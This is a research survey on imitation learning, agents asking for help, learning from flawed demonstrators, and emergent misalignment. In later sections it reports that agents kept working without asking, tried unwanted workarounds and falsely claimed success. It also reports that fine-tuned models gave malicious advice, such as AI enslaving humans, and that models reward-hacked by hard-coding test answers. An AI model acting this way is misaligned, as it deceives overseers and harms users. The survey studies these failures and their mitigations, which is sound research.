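*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removes the need to keep weights on models by assuming that advice carries over between similar situations. Under this assumption, if a mentor has shown the right action for situation x′, taking it in situation x increases the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. The agent can then ask for help when its current situation is too far from every situation it has been advised on.

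This assumption isn't enough by itself. They prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, they give an algorithm whose rate of asking and total added risk over the whole run both go to zero as the run gets longer. Standard theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which a system could achieve while making one fatal mistake in a million steps.

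*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have lasting effects and nothing resets. It guarantees that total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the run.

These algorithms still need to know the mentor's policy class. The assumption about similar situations is also strong for computer commands, since nearly identical commands can do very different things. It only has to hold for some measure of similarity, such as one that puts commands with different effects far apart, but an agent's designer has no simple way to check that such a measure exists.

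### Robots that ask when they are unsure

Engineers have built simpler versions for robots and simulated cars, mostly as extensions of DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the situations that the learner reaches. Cohen and colleagues review several:

- Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a separate predictor to estimate the imitator's error, and had the imitator ask for help when the estimate passed a threshold.
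- Menda and colleagues (2019) trained several imitators and gave control to the demonstrator when they disagreed too much, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. The demonstrator also took over when the chosen action was too far from their own.
- Hoque and colleagues (2021) used one threshold for asking and a lower one for giving control back. An imitator whose estimated error hovers around a single threshold would hand over control again and again, which is tiring for a person. Their version asks more questions in total but interrupts less often.

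*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide which visited situations to send to the expert. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. Taylor and colleagues argue that such a rate isn't good enough where a single error could be very harmful. Conformal prediction also relies on new cases statistically resembling old ones, an assumption that often fails when an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

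Cohen and colleagues report that the methods they review were efficient and limited losses, but all the experiments used tasks that restart. The thresholds also depend on estimates that may be wrong in the situations that matter. An error predictor has only past errors to learn from, and several networks trained on the same demonstrations may all confidently make the same mistake.

### Stopping when the dynamics change

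Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, proved guarantees for an imitator that stops when the world responds differently from how it did in training. The learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but recordings of only the same expert's situations in the new environment. For example, a company might have full data from its own cars but only dashcam videos from a new city, which don't include the driver's steering commands. The new dynamics can differ from the old in any way.

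The SeqRejectron algorithm first collects every candidate policy that matches all the complete recordings. It picks one of these to act and a small group of others as validators. The acting policy stops when a validator would have done something else. To choose the validators, the algorithm uses the recordings from the new environment. It finds the first moment in each recording when each candidate disagrees with the acting policy. It then chooses validators so that, whichever candidate is the true expert, the first disagreement from a validator rarely comes later than the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and among the candidates, the system therefore usually stops before it departs from what the expert would do.

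This takes surprisingly few validators. Allowing a late stop in 1 percent of the recordings requires groups of at most 100, however many candidates there are and however long the task is. The algorithm draws several such groups at random to make the result more certain. With n recordings of each type, the probability of stopping in the training environment and the regret in the new one, as a fraction of the largest possible cost, are both at most

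$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\log|\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2(5/\delta) \rceil$$

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidate policies and 95 percent confidence, a limit of 10 percent takes about a million recordings of each type, and a limit of 1 percent takes about 100 million. Experts who act partly at random need more. For them, the imitator adds up the differences between its own probabilities and each validator's, and stops when a total passes a set budget. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the guarantee weakens gradually. When the best candidate departs from the expert in 1 percent of runs, the limits on stopping and regret rise by something on the order of 10 percentage points.

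Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in five simulated environments, with 30 demonstrations each. When the imitator stopped, the expert took over. The researchers set the threshold to keep handovers at or below 5 percent in a set of runs in the training environment. They then measured how much of the performance gap between plain cloning and the expert the system closed in the new environment.

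| Environment | Change | Share of gap closed | Handovers in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The careful choice of validators clearly beat a random choice only in Pendulum. In the other four environments, random validators did about as well, and so did a simple rule that stopped when enough of the networks disagreed. Whether the networks could disagree mattered more. In BipedalWalker, copies trained on resampled demonstrations closed only 16 percent of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with the acting policy in the new environment closed the 51 percent shown in the table. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the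 same action in every training situation, so the ordinary copies all learned that action and never stopped.

Milder changes were harder to handle. When the walking robot kept 60 percent of its torque, or had to walk in wind, the method closed only 11 to 14 percent of the gap. After a single shove at the start, it closed none, because the situations that followed looked like those in training. In Space Invaders with one type of expert, handing over late did worse than never handing over.

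The guarantee requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, which may not exist before deployment. It limits how often the imitator stops in training but not in the new environment, where it might stop in nearly every run. It also assumes that the expert follows the same rule in both environments, but a driver may not do so when the van is heavily loaded. Goel and colleagues extend their result to experts who behave differently, but the guarantee weakens as the difference grows.

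The basic guarantee counts only penalties incurred before the imitator stops, so it ignores whatever happens after a car stops in the fast lane of a highway. Goel and colleagues also analyze the whole run, including what happens after the expert takes over, but they assume that the expert can take over at any time without penalty.

### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

Recent tests of language-model agents measure whether an agent asks questions when it has an ordinary way to do so, without using any of these algorithms. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models from 2025 each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43 percent of the way through its actions.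 Claude's came 50 percent of the way through, and by either point an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

The software around a model also affects its performance. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed information from 48 tasks and ran different models with different harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's input and carry out its actions. The same change of harness could increase the number of tasks one model completed and reduce it for another. A result for a model therefore may not apply to a product built on it.

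Agents may not ask for help even when they have clear evidence that they need it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took software repair tasks that agents could solve and added one of twelve obstacles that only someone outside could remove. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to know that it needed outside help. Across eight leading models and 19,371 runs, nearly every run that needed outside help reached that step, usually early on, yet about a third of these runs continued until the agent had used up its budget. Some agents tried unwanted workarounds or claimed a success that the record didn't support. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the marked step.

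The theories above treat recognizing ignorance as the hard part and assume that a system will ask for help once it does so. In these tests, the agents mostly had evidence of their ignorance but continued. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches agents to complete tasks. Ordinary demonstrations may add to the problem, because competent demonstrators rarely get stuck and so give few examples of asking for help.

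Two simple measures helped. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a dedicated tool for requesting help, the share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. For models that ignored the tool, adding a separate monitor nearly tripled how often they succeeded once someone had removed the obstacle.

Training can also improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five gaps in each coding or database task, which the agent discovers only as it works. The researchers used RL to reward a model for asking about more of these gaps and wasting fewer questions. The model improved at both and completed more tasks. But this kind of training doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the model will fail to ask when it matters, which KWIK learning and the later theories were designed to provide.

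## What can be learned from demonstrators who make mistakes?

An imitator that asks for help depends on good answers, and recorded data are usually worse than a considered answer. They mix examples from skilled and careless people without marking which are which. Behavior cloning copies good and bad behavior in the proportions it finds in the data. If 5 percent of recorded drivers ran a certain red light, a perfect copy runs it 5 percent of the time.

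To do better than that, a learner needs something besides the recordings. The main approaches differ in what they add.

| Approach | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational model | A formula for how people err | Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones |
| Weighting by quality | Some trusted demonstrations, or a measurable sign of skill | Good behavior resembles the trusted examples or shows the sign |
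| Learning from rankings | Judgments of which run was better | Whatever separates bad runs from decent ones also separates decent ones from excellent ones |
| Selection by effect | Trial runs of the trained policy | The test of success captures what matters |

### Treating mistakes as noise

The noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, is the usual starting point for inferring a reward from imperfect behavior. It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

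$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose keeping to the lane is worth 2 points more to a driver than drifting out of it. The driver keeps to the lane 88 percent of the time with β = 1 and 98 percent of the time with β = 2. With β = 0, the driver chooses at random. The learner looks for a reward that makes the recorded actions likely, and can treat an occasional bad action as a mistake.

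The noisy-rationality model fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If a driver always brakes late because they underestimate stopping distances, the model can't treat this as an accident, so the learner infers that the driver likes stopping close to the car ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work showing that repeated errors distort the inference in this way. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality can leave the learner worse off than if it had kept its initial guess about the reward.

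Some wrong assumptions matter more than others. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a wrong value of β does no harm, since it only rescales the reward. But for wide classes of models, if there is even a tiny error about how much the person values later rewards, or about how the world responds to actions, the learned reward is no longer guaranteed to be close to the true one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with the responses a person is judging, to offset cognitive biases.

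Even if the formula is exactly right, many rewards fit the same behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial example, which rewards each action with the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits perfectly but only restates what the person did, so it may predict the wrong behavior in a new environment. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavior determines the reward only up to a "potential", which works like a bonus that the person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Experiments that show how people behave in different environments could help determine which reward is right.

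### Weighting demonstrations by quality

A learner can also skip the reward and copy some demonstrations more than others. The method that Yoon and Seo tested on noisy simulated robots does this by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-w(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\big], \qquad w = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

where d is a second network's estimate of the probability that an action came from a trusted expert rather than from the recordings of unknown quality. An action with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with d = 0.2 gets 0.25.

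The second network needs trusted examples to learn from. Experts are expensive, so trusted examples are usually far scarcer than the other recordings, and Yoon and Seo note that this imbalance can bias the network. The network also measures resemblance to the experts, so it may give a low weight to a good action that no trusted expert took. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) tries to do without a trusted set by using a language-based filter to pick out likely expert data from an unlabeled mixture.

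Skilled robot operators also tend to move smoothly, which a program can measure without labels. *Learning from the Best* (2026) ranked demonstrations by smoothness and trained policies only on the highest-ranked ones. On a simulated task in which two robot arms move an object, training on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations improved the success rate by 16 percent over using all of them. But *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) found that two simple measures, path length and abruptness of movement, tracked quality in some tasks and not in others. Its own measure, based on the frequencies in the recorded motion, did better. Policies trained on the half of the data that this measure ranked highest were competitive with policies trained on data selected by true quality.

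Smoothness is evidence of skill at moving a robot arm, but it reveals little about judgment. A reckless driver can steer very smoothly.

### Learning a reward from rankings

Because people can judge runs that they couldn't have demonstrated themselves, a learner can also use their comparisons. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, describe work by Brown and colleagues that learned from such preferences over imperfect demonstrations. A standard way to do this is to train a network to give each run τ a total reward R(τ), so that the probability of a person preferring run 1 to run 2 is

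$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau_1))}{\exp(R(\tau_1)) + \exp(R(\tau_2))}$$

This applies the same noisy-rational formula to the person who judges the runs rather than the one who performs them. RL then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

A policy trained on ranked demonstrations can end up better than all of them. Suppose that three drivers drift an average of 60, 40 and 20 centimeters from the middle of the lane, and that a judge ranks them in that order from worst to best. A network that learns to reward less drift will give the highest reward to zero drift, which none of the drivers achieved. Extrapolation can also go wrong. If the better drives were also slightly faster, the network might learn to reward speed, and a policy trained on that reward would drive faster than anyone in the recordings.

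Later versions, by Brown and colleagues and then Chen and colleagues, don't need a judge. They generate new runs with added noise and rank them automatically, assuming that more noise makes a run worse. This teaches the learner to avoid failures that noise causes, but it can't correct a habit that all the demonstrators share. If every driver speeds, the runs without noise will include speeding and still rank highest.

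### Selecting data by its effect on the policy

Instead of judging demonstrations by how they look, a developer can measure what they do to the trained policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it many times, scoring each run 1 for success and −1 for failure.
3. For each action in these runs, estimate how much its probability would change if a given demonstration had slightly more weight in training. Multiply by the run's score and add up the results.
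4. Rank the demonstrations by their totals, remove the lowest and retrain.

A demonstration therefore ranks high if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. The estimates in step 3 use calculus, which avoids retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn.

In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to robot models with billions of parameters, in one case reducing the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. They tested it on a real robot with six tasks, 25 trials per task and 720 demonstrations.

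| Training data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 60.0% |
| Two thirds, selected by effect | 68.0% |
| Two thirds, selected at random | 50.0% |
| Two thirds, selected by a quality score | 47.3% |

The gap between 68 and 60 percent is 12 successes in 150 trials and could be chance, but the gap between selection by effect and selection by quality is too large to be chance. All 720 demonstrations were already of high quality, which may explain why a quality score helped little. Xu and colleagues also found in simulation that the subsets with the highest quality scores did not produce the best policies.

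This method again requires a reward, in the form of a test of success. It can remove demonstrations that make a robot drop things, but 150 trials are unlikely to reveal a demonstration that leads to an injury once in 10,000 runs.

### Can behavior alone reveal what a person wants?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner must add assumptions of this kind. They describe a person by a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner has the person's exact policy, π, so it can predict everything the person will do, and it searches for the pair (p, R) that produced π.

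For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Suppose a driver always takes a slow route to work. The following explanations all predict this equally well:

- The driver wants to arrive quickly but misjudges the traffic.
- The driver wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and is perfectly rational.
- The driver wants, at every moment, to avoid exactly what they are doing, and always makes the worst choice.
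- The driver wants nothing, and follows this route regardless.

Watching the driver in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can fit any behavior in any situation. The choice between these explanations matters when a system acts on the driver's behalf. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret is at least half the maximum under some possible reward function.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. They show that this doesn't help either:

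1. Given any explanation, a few more lines of code apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy.
2. A few further lines turn the policy into any of the last three explanations above. The second, for example, needs only a reward of 1 for the action that the policy takes and 0 for all others.
3. Each of these three explanations is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

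The same reasoning shows that a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. A planner that tries to maximize R behaves exactly like one that tries to minimize −R, and changing one into the other takes only a line or two of code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to include the size of every bias in every setting. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that a reasonable explanation also contains information that is not in the behavior itself, since people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short.

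The result is a problem for a system that tries to give people what they want rather than copy what they would have done. A system that only copies can do so perfectly without choosing among the explanations, because they all predict the same actions.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small set of them into the learner. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much a method may have to assume in practice. It estimates preferences and errors together, but only after assuming a formula for each, including terms for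 occasional lapses and for repeating the previous choice.

A learner could also study people's mistakes in tasks where the goal is known, such as games, and then apply what it learns to other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this by training a neural network as the planner. Learning the biases helped a little, but the network planned so much worse than an exact method that the exact method did better overall, even with slightly wrong assumptions about the person.

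Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, using many examples of behavior paired with the true reward. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. They prove that with enough data, the method makes the best possible use of the behavior, provided that people make the same kinds of mistakes when it is used as they did in the training data. The method avoids the theorem because the known rewards are extra information. It is hard to see where such data would come from for goals that people disagree about or can't state.

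Another response is to intervene. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied simulated users who learn which of several slot machines pays best. A user who overlooks a third of all wins behaves exactly like an attentive user in a world where every machine pays out two thirds as often, so an observer who sees only which machines a user plays cannot tell the two apart, no matter how long they watch.

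The observer can, however, detect confirmation bias, in which people who already trust a machine explain away its losses. To test for it, the observer makes that machine lose many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the machine, while a biased one keeps playing. The test doesn't work for users who overlook wins, because a run of forced losses contains no wins. It also requires deliberately making people fail, which would be hard to justify outside a harmless game.

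*Human irrationality* found that irrational behavior can reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behavior does, if the learner models the irrationality correctly. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always chooses tea, however slight the preference. Someone who mistakenly chooses coffee more often when the preference is slight also reveals how strong the preference is.

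The theorem rules out only learning without assumptions, so the practical question is how accurate the assumptions have to be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the standard models of behavior are wrong in most applications, which can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models reduce those errors. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a more worrying result. In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behavior can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

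### How a copy can outperform every demonstrator

An imitator can sometimes outperform its demonstrators without inferring any reward. Suppose that in each chess position, every player picks the right move 70 percent of the time and each of three wrong moves 10 percent of the time. An imitator that matches these frequencies also picks the right move 70 percent of the time, but one that always plays the most common move is always right.

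Language models have a setting for this, called temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the copy chooses each move as often as the demonstrators did. At τ = 0.5, the probability of the right move in the example rises from 70 to 94 percent. As τ approaches zero, it approaches 100 percent, so the copy in effect makes whichever move was most common among the demonstrators.

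In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, each only on games between players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and results but no ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score more than 90 percent against one rated 1000. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional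 blunders that differ from player to player.

The model trained on chess players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves in common positions varied less, which leaves less to average out. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Averaging removes errors from what people already do, and they stress that their results give no evidence that it can produce solutions beyond those of human experts.

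Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, measured the effect with made-up facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it answered close to 20 percent correctly.

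### What happens when people share an error?

Voting, in which the learner always takes the demonstrators' most common action, makes an error worse when most demonstrators share it. If 60 percent of drivers roll through a certain stop sign, a faithful copy rolls through 60 percent of the time, but a learner that uses voting never stops. Voting also removes rare harmful actions, such as one that only 1 percent of demonstrators would take.

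Whether imitating the majority makes a copy safer depends on which mistakes people share. Psychologists have found many systematic mistakes, including overconfidence and underestimating how long tasks will take. A copy of the majority would make these mistakes more consistently than any one person does.

Abreu and colleagues found that a model that imitates people can still overcome their shared misconceptions if experts write mostly about what they know. If most people are wrong about a legal question but lawyers write most of the text about it, the most common answer in that text may be right. In simulations where experts wrote this way, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts with different specialties.

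The model could also sometimes combine two facts when no single expert knew both. It correctly answered 34 percent of questions that needed one fact from each of two specialties, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When the model first wrote down the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly.

Another way to avoid copying common errors is to label demonstrators by skill, so that a model can learn from everyone and then imitate only the best. Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves, takes the player's rating as an input. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions where the model blundered when set to a low rating and found the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers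 were about 96 percent accurate at every rating, so even at low ratings the model represented the threats it failed to act on.

Retraining only the model's final layer to choose the best move raised its accuracy at ratings below 1200 from 14 to 83 percent on new positions of this kind. An imitator of weak players may therefore be capable of much more than it displays, which matters when developers use a model's behavior to judge what it could do. But the model could already find the best move in these positions at a high rating, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only on weak players would contain the same knowledge.

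Chess ratings are unusually good labels because they come from thousands of games with clear results. Nobody has a comparable rating for honesty or good judgment. Ratings also help only with mistakes that better players avoid. To correct an error that even the best demonstrators make, a developer needs another source of information, such as the measured outcomes that RL uses.

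## Does copying bad behavior in one task spread to others?

The imitators in the previous section copied mistakes only in the task they were learning. For example, a chess model trained on weak players loses at chess. But in 2025, Betley and co-authors found that language models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

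### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for ordinary help, and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw it didn't mention. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the journal version, SFT on these examples made OpenAI's GPT-4o write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

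Most of this research uses the same eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control sets from the original experiment.

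| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming help | Insecure code, with no warning | About 20% |
| Secure | Ordinary programming help | Secure code | Little or none |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Little or none |

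The educational and insecure sets have the same answers, so the code alone can't explain the effect. In behavior cloning, the request is part of the situation the model learns to respond to. A model that imitates the educational set learns to write insecure code for people who want it, whereas one that imitates the insecure set learns to harm people who asked for help.

The effect doesn't disappear completely, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and put the test questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials for "legitimate purposes". On average, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none for a model trained on secure code. GPT-4o's rate was 0.3 percent. When GPT-4o was trained on the insecure set, prompts resembling the coding tasks raised its rate from 20 to 65 percent.

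### Which data and models show the effect?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect isn't just the loss of safety training.

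Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as imitation. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers, and it became misaligned too. Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports that training on unusual aesthetic preferences made 5.9 percent of a model's coherent answers misaligned. In such data, the assistant might say it likes out-of-tune recorder solos.

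Newer models vary widely in how much bad behavior spreads from one task to others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior. Their score is the increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57 and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.31. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored much lower, at 0.08 and 0.001. Model size had no clear effect on the scores.

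These low scores may not mean that newer models are safer. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.43 for deception. The fine-tuning method trains a small set of added weights, and it left part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral-3-14B became 6.7 percentage points worse on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mere errors. The closed models in the experiments above, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, date from 2025 or earlier.

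The results also depend on which questions the models are asked. Averaged over the eight open models, training on insecure code produced essentially no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although other tests showed an increase in discrimination. Across all the fine-tuned models, the original questions measured the overall amount of misbehavior fairly well but often did not show which behaviors had changed.

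### Is the model inferring a character?

The leading explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many authors and characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, fine-tuning examples act as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

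A simple calculation shows how training on insecure code could lead to bad behavior in other tasks, although training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Suppose the initial odds are 999 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious. An honest character puts an unrequested security flaw in the code 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one does so 50 percent of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two examples the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious character would also give harmful advice about money or health, which is why the behavior spreads. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, and the odds hardly change.

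Wang and colleagues found evidence for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. Of the 2.1 million features, a "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. This feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models also mentioned a new character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their chains of thought.

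*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Su et al., 2026) compared training data written in character with data that was merely wrong. The in-character data caused stronger misalignment that carried over to more situations.

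However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to questions closer to their training data. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply replace the Assistant with a villain, since the villain should then appear everywhere. The paper measured distance for 822 questions by comparing the original model's internal activity on each question with its average activity on the training prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. Models that were only told to act evil showed almost no such pattern on average, though individual models varied a lot.

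They also tested whether different kinds of bad data produce the same internal change. After training on bad medical advice, one open model gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the pattern of internal activity they had linked to its misalignment, the rate fell to 1.3 percent. When they instead removed the corresponding pattern found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 percent. If both kinds of training had produced the same evil character, removing either pattern should have lowered the rate.

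These results are evidence against a single bad character that appears in every context, but a model could still adopt one only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues suggest this, and it would explain why models misbehave more on prompts that resemble the training data. The theory is still incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that it doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of the competing explanations have used different models, data and training methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

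### Asking for the bad behavior during training

If bad examples do harm because they suggest a bad character, an innocent reason for the behavior should reduce the harm. In inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced at the same time, developers provide such a reason by including an instruction to produce the bad behavior in the training examples. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

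Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested inoculation prompting, in their paper *Inoculation Prompting*, on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. They think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

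They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three data sets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. This almost eliminated the misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention flawed code did not have this benefit.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the technique against reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts asked for this cheating, the model cheated less in later use and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, it even wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example was a cheat.

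Inoculation has also worked in RL. Dubiński and colleagues report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's production RL, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), reward hackers trained with inoculation scored about as well on alignment as models that never learned to hack. Using synthetic documents to teach a model beforehand that hacking was acceptable did not provide the same protection.

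Small changes in wording can reduce the benefit. In a test on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues told the model to "behave" as if the user's answer were right. The instruction became much less effective when they changed "behave" to "respond". Their early experiments suggest that longer training can also weaken the method. Two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked. Developers also have to know about the bad behavior in advance to describe it. The best instructions are usually those that make the untrained model misbehave, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to do so, possibly because the model refused them.

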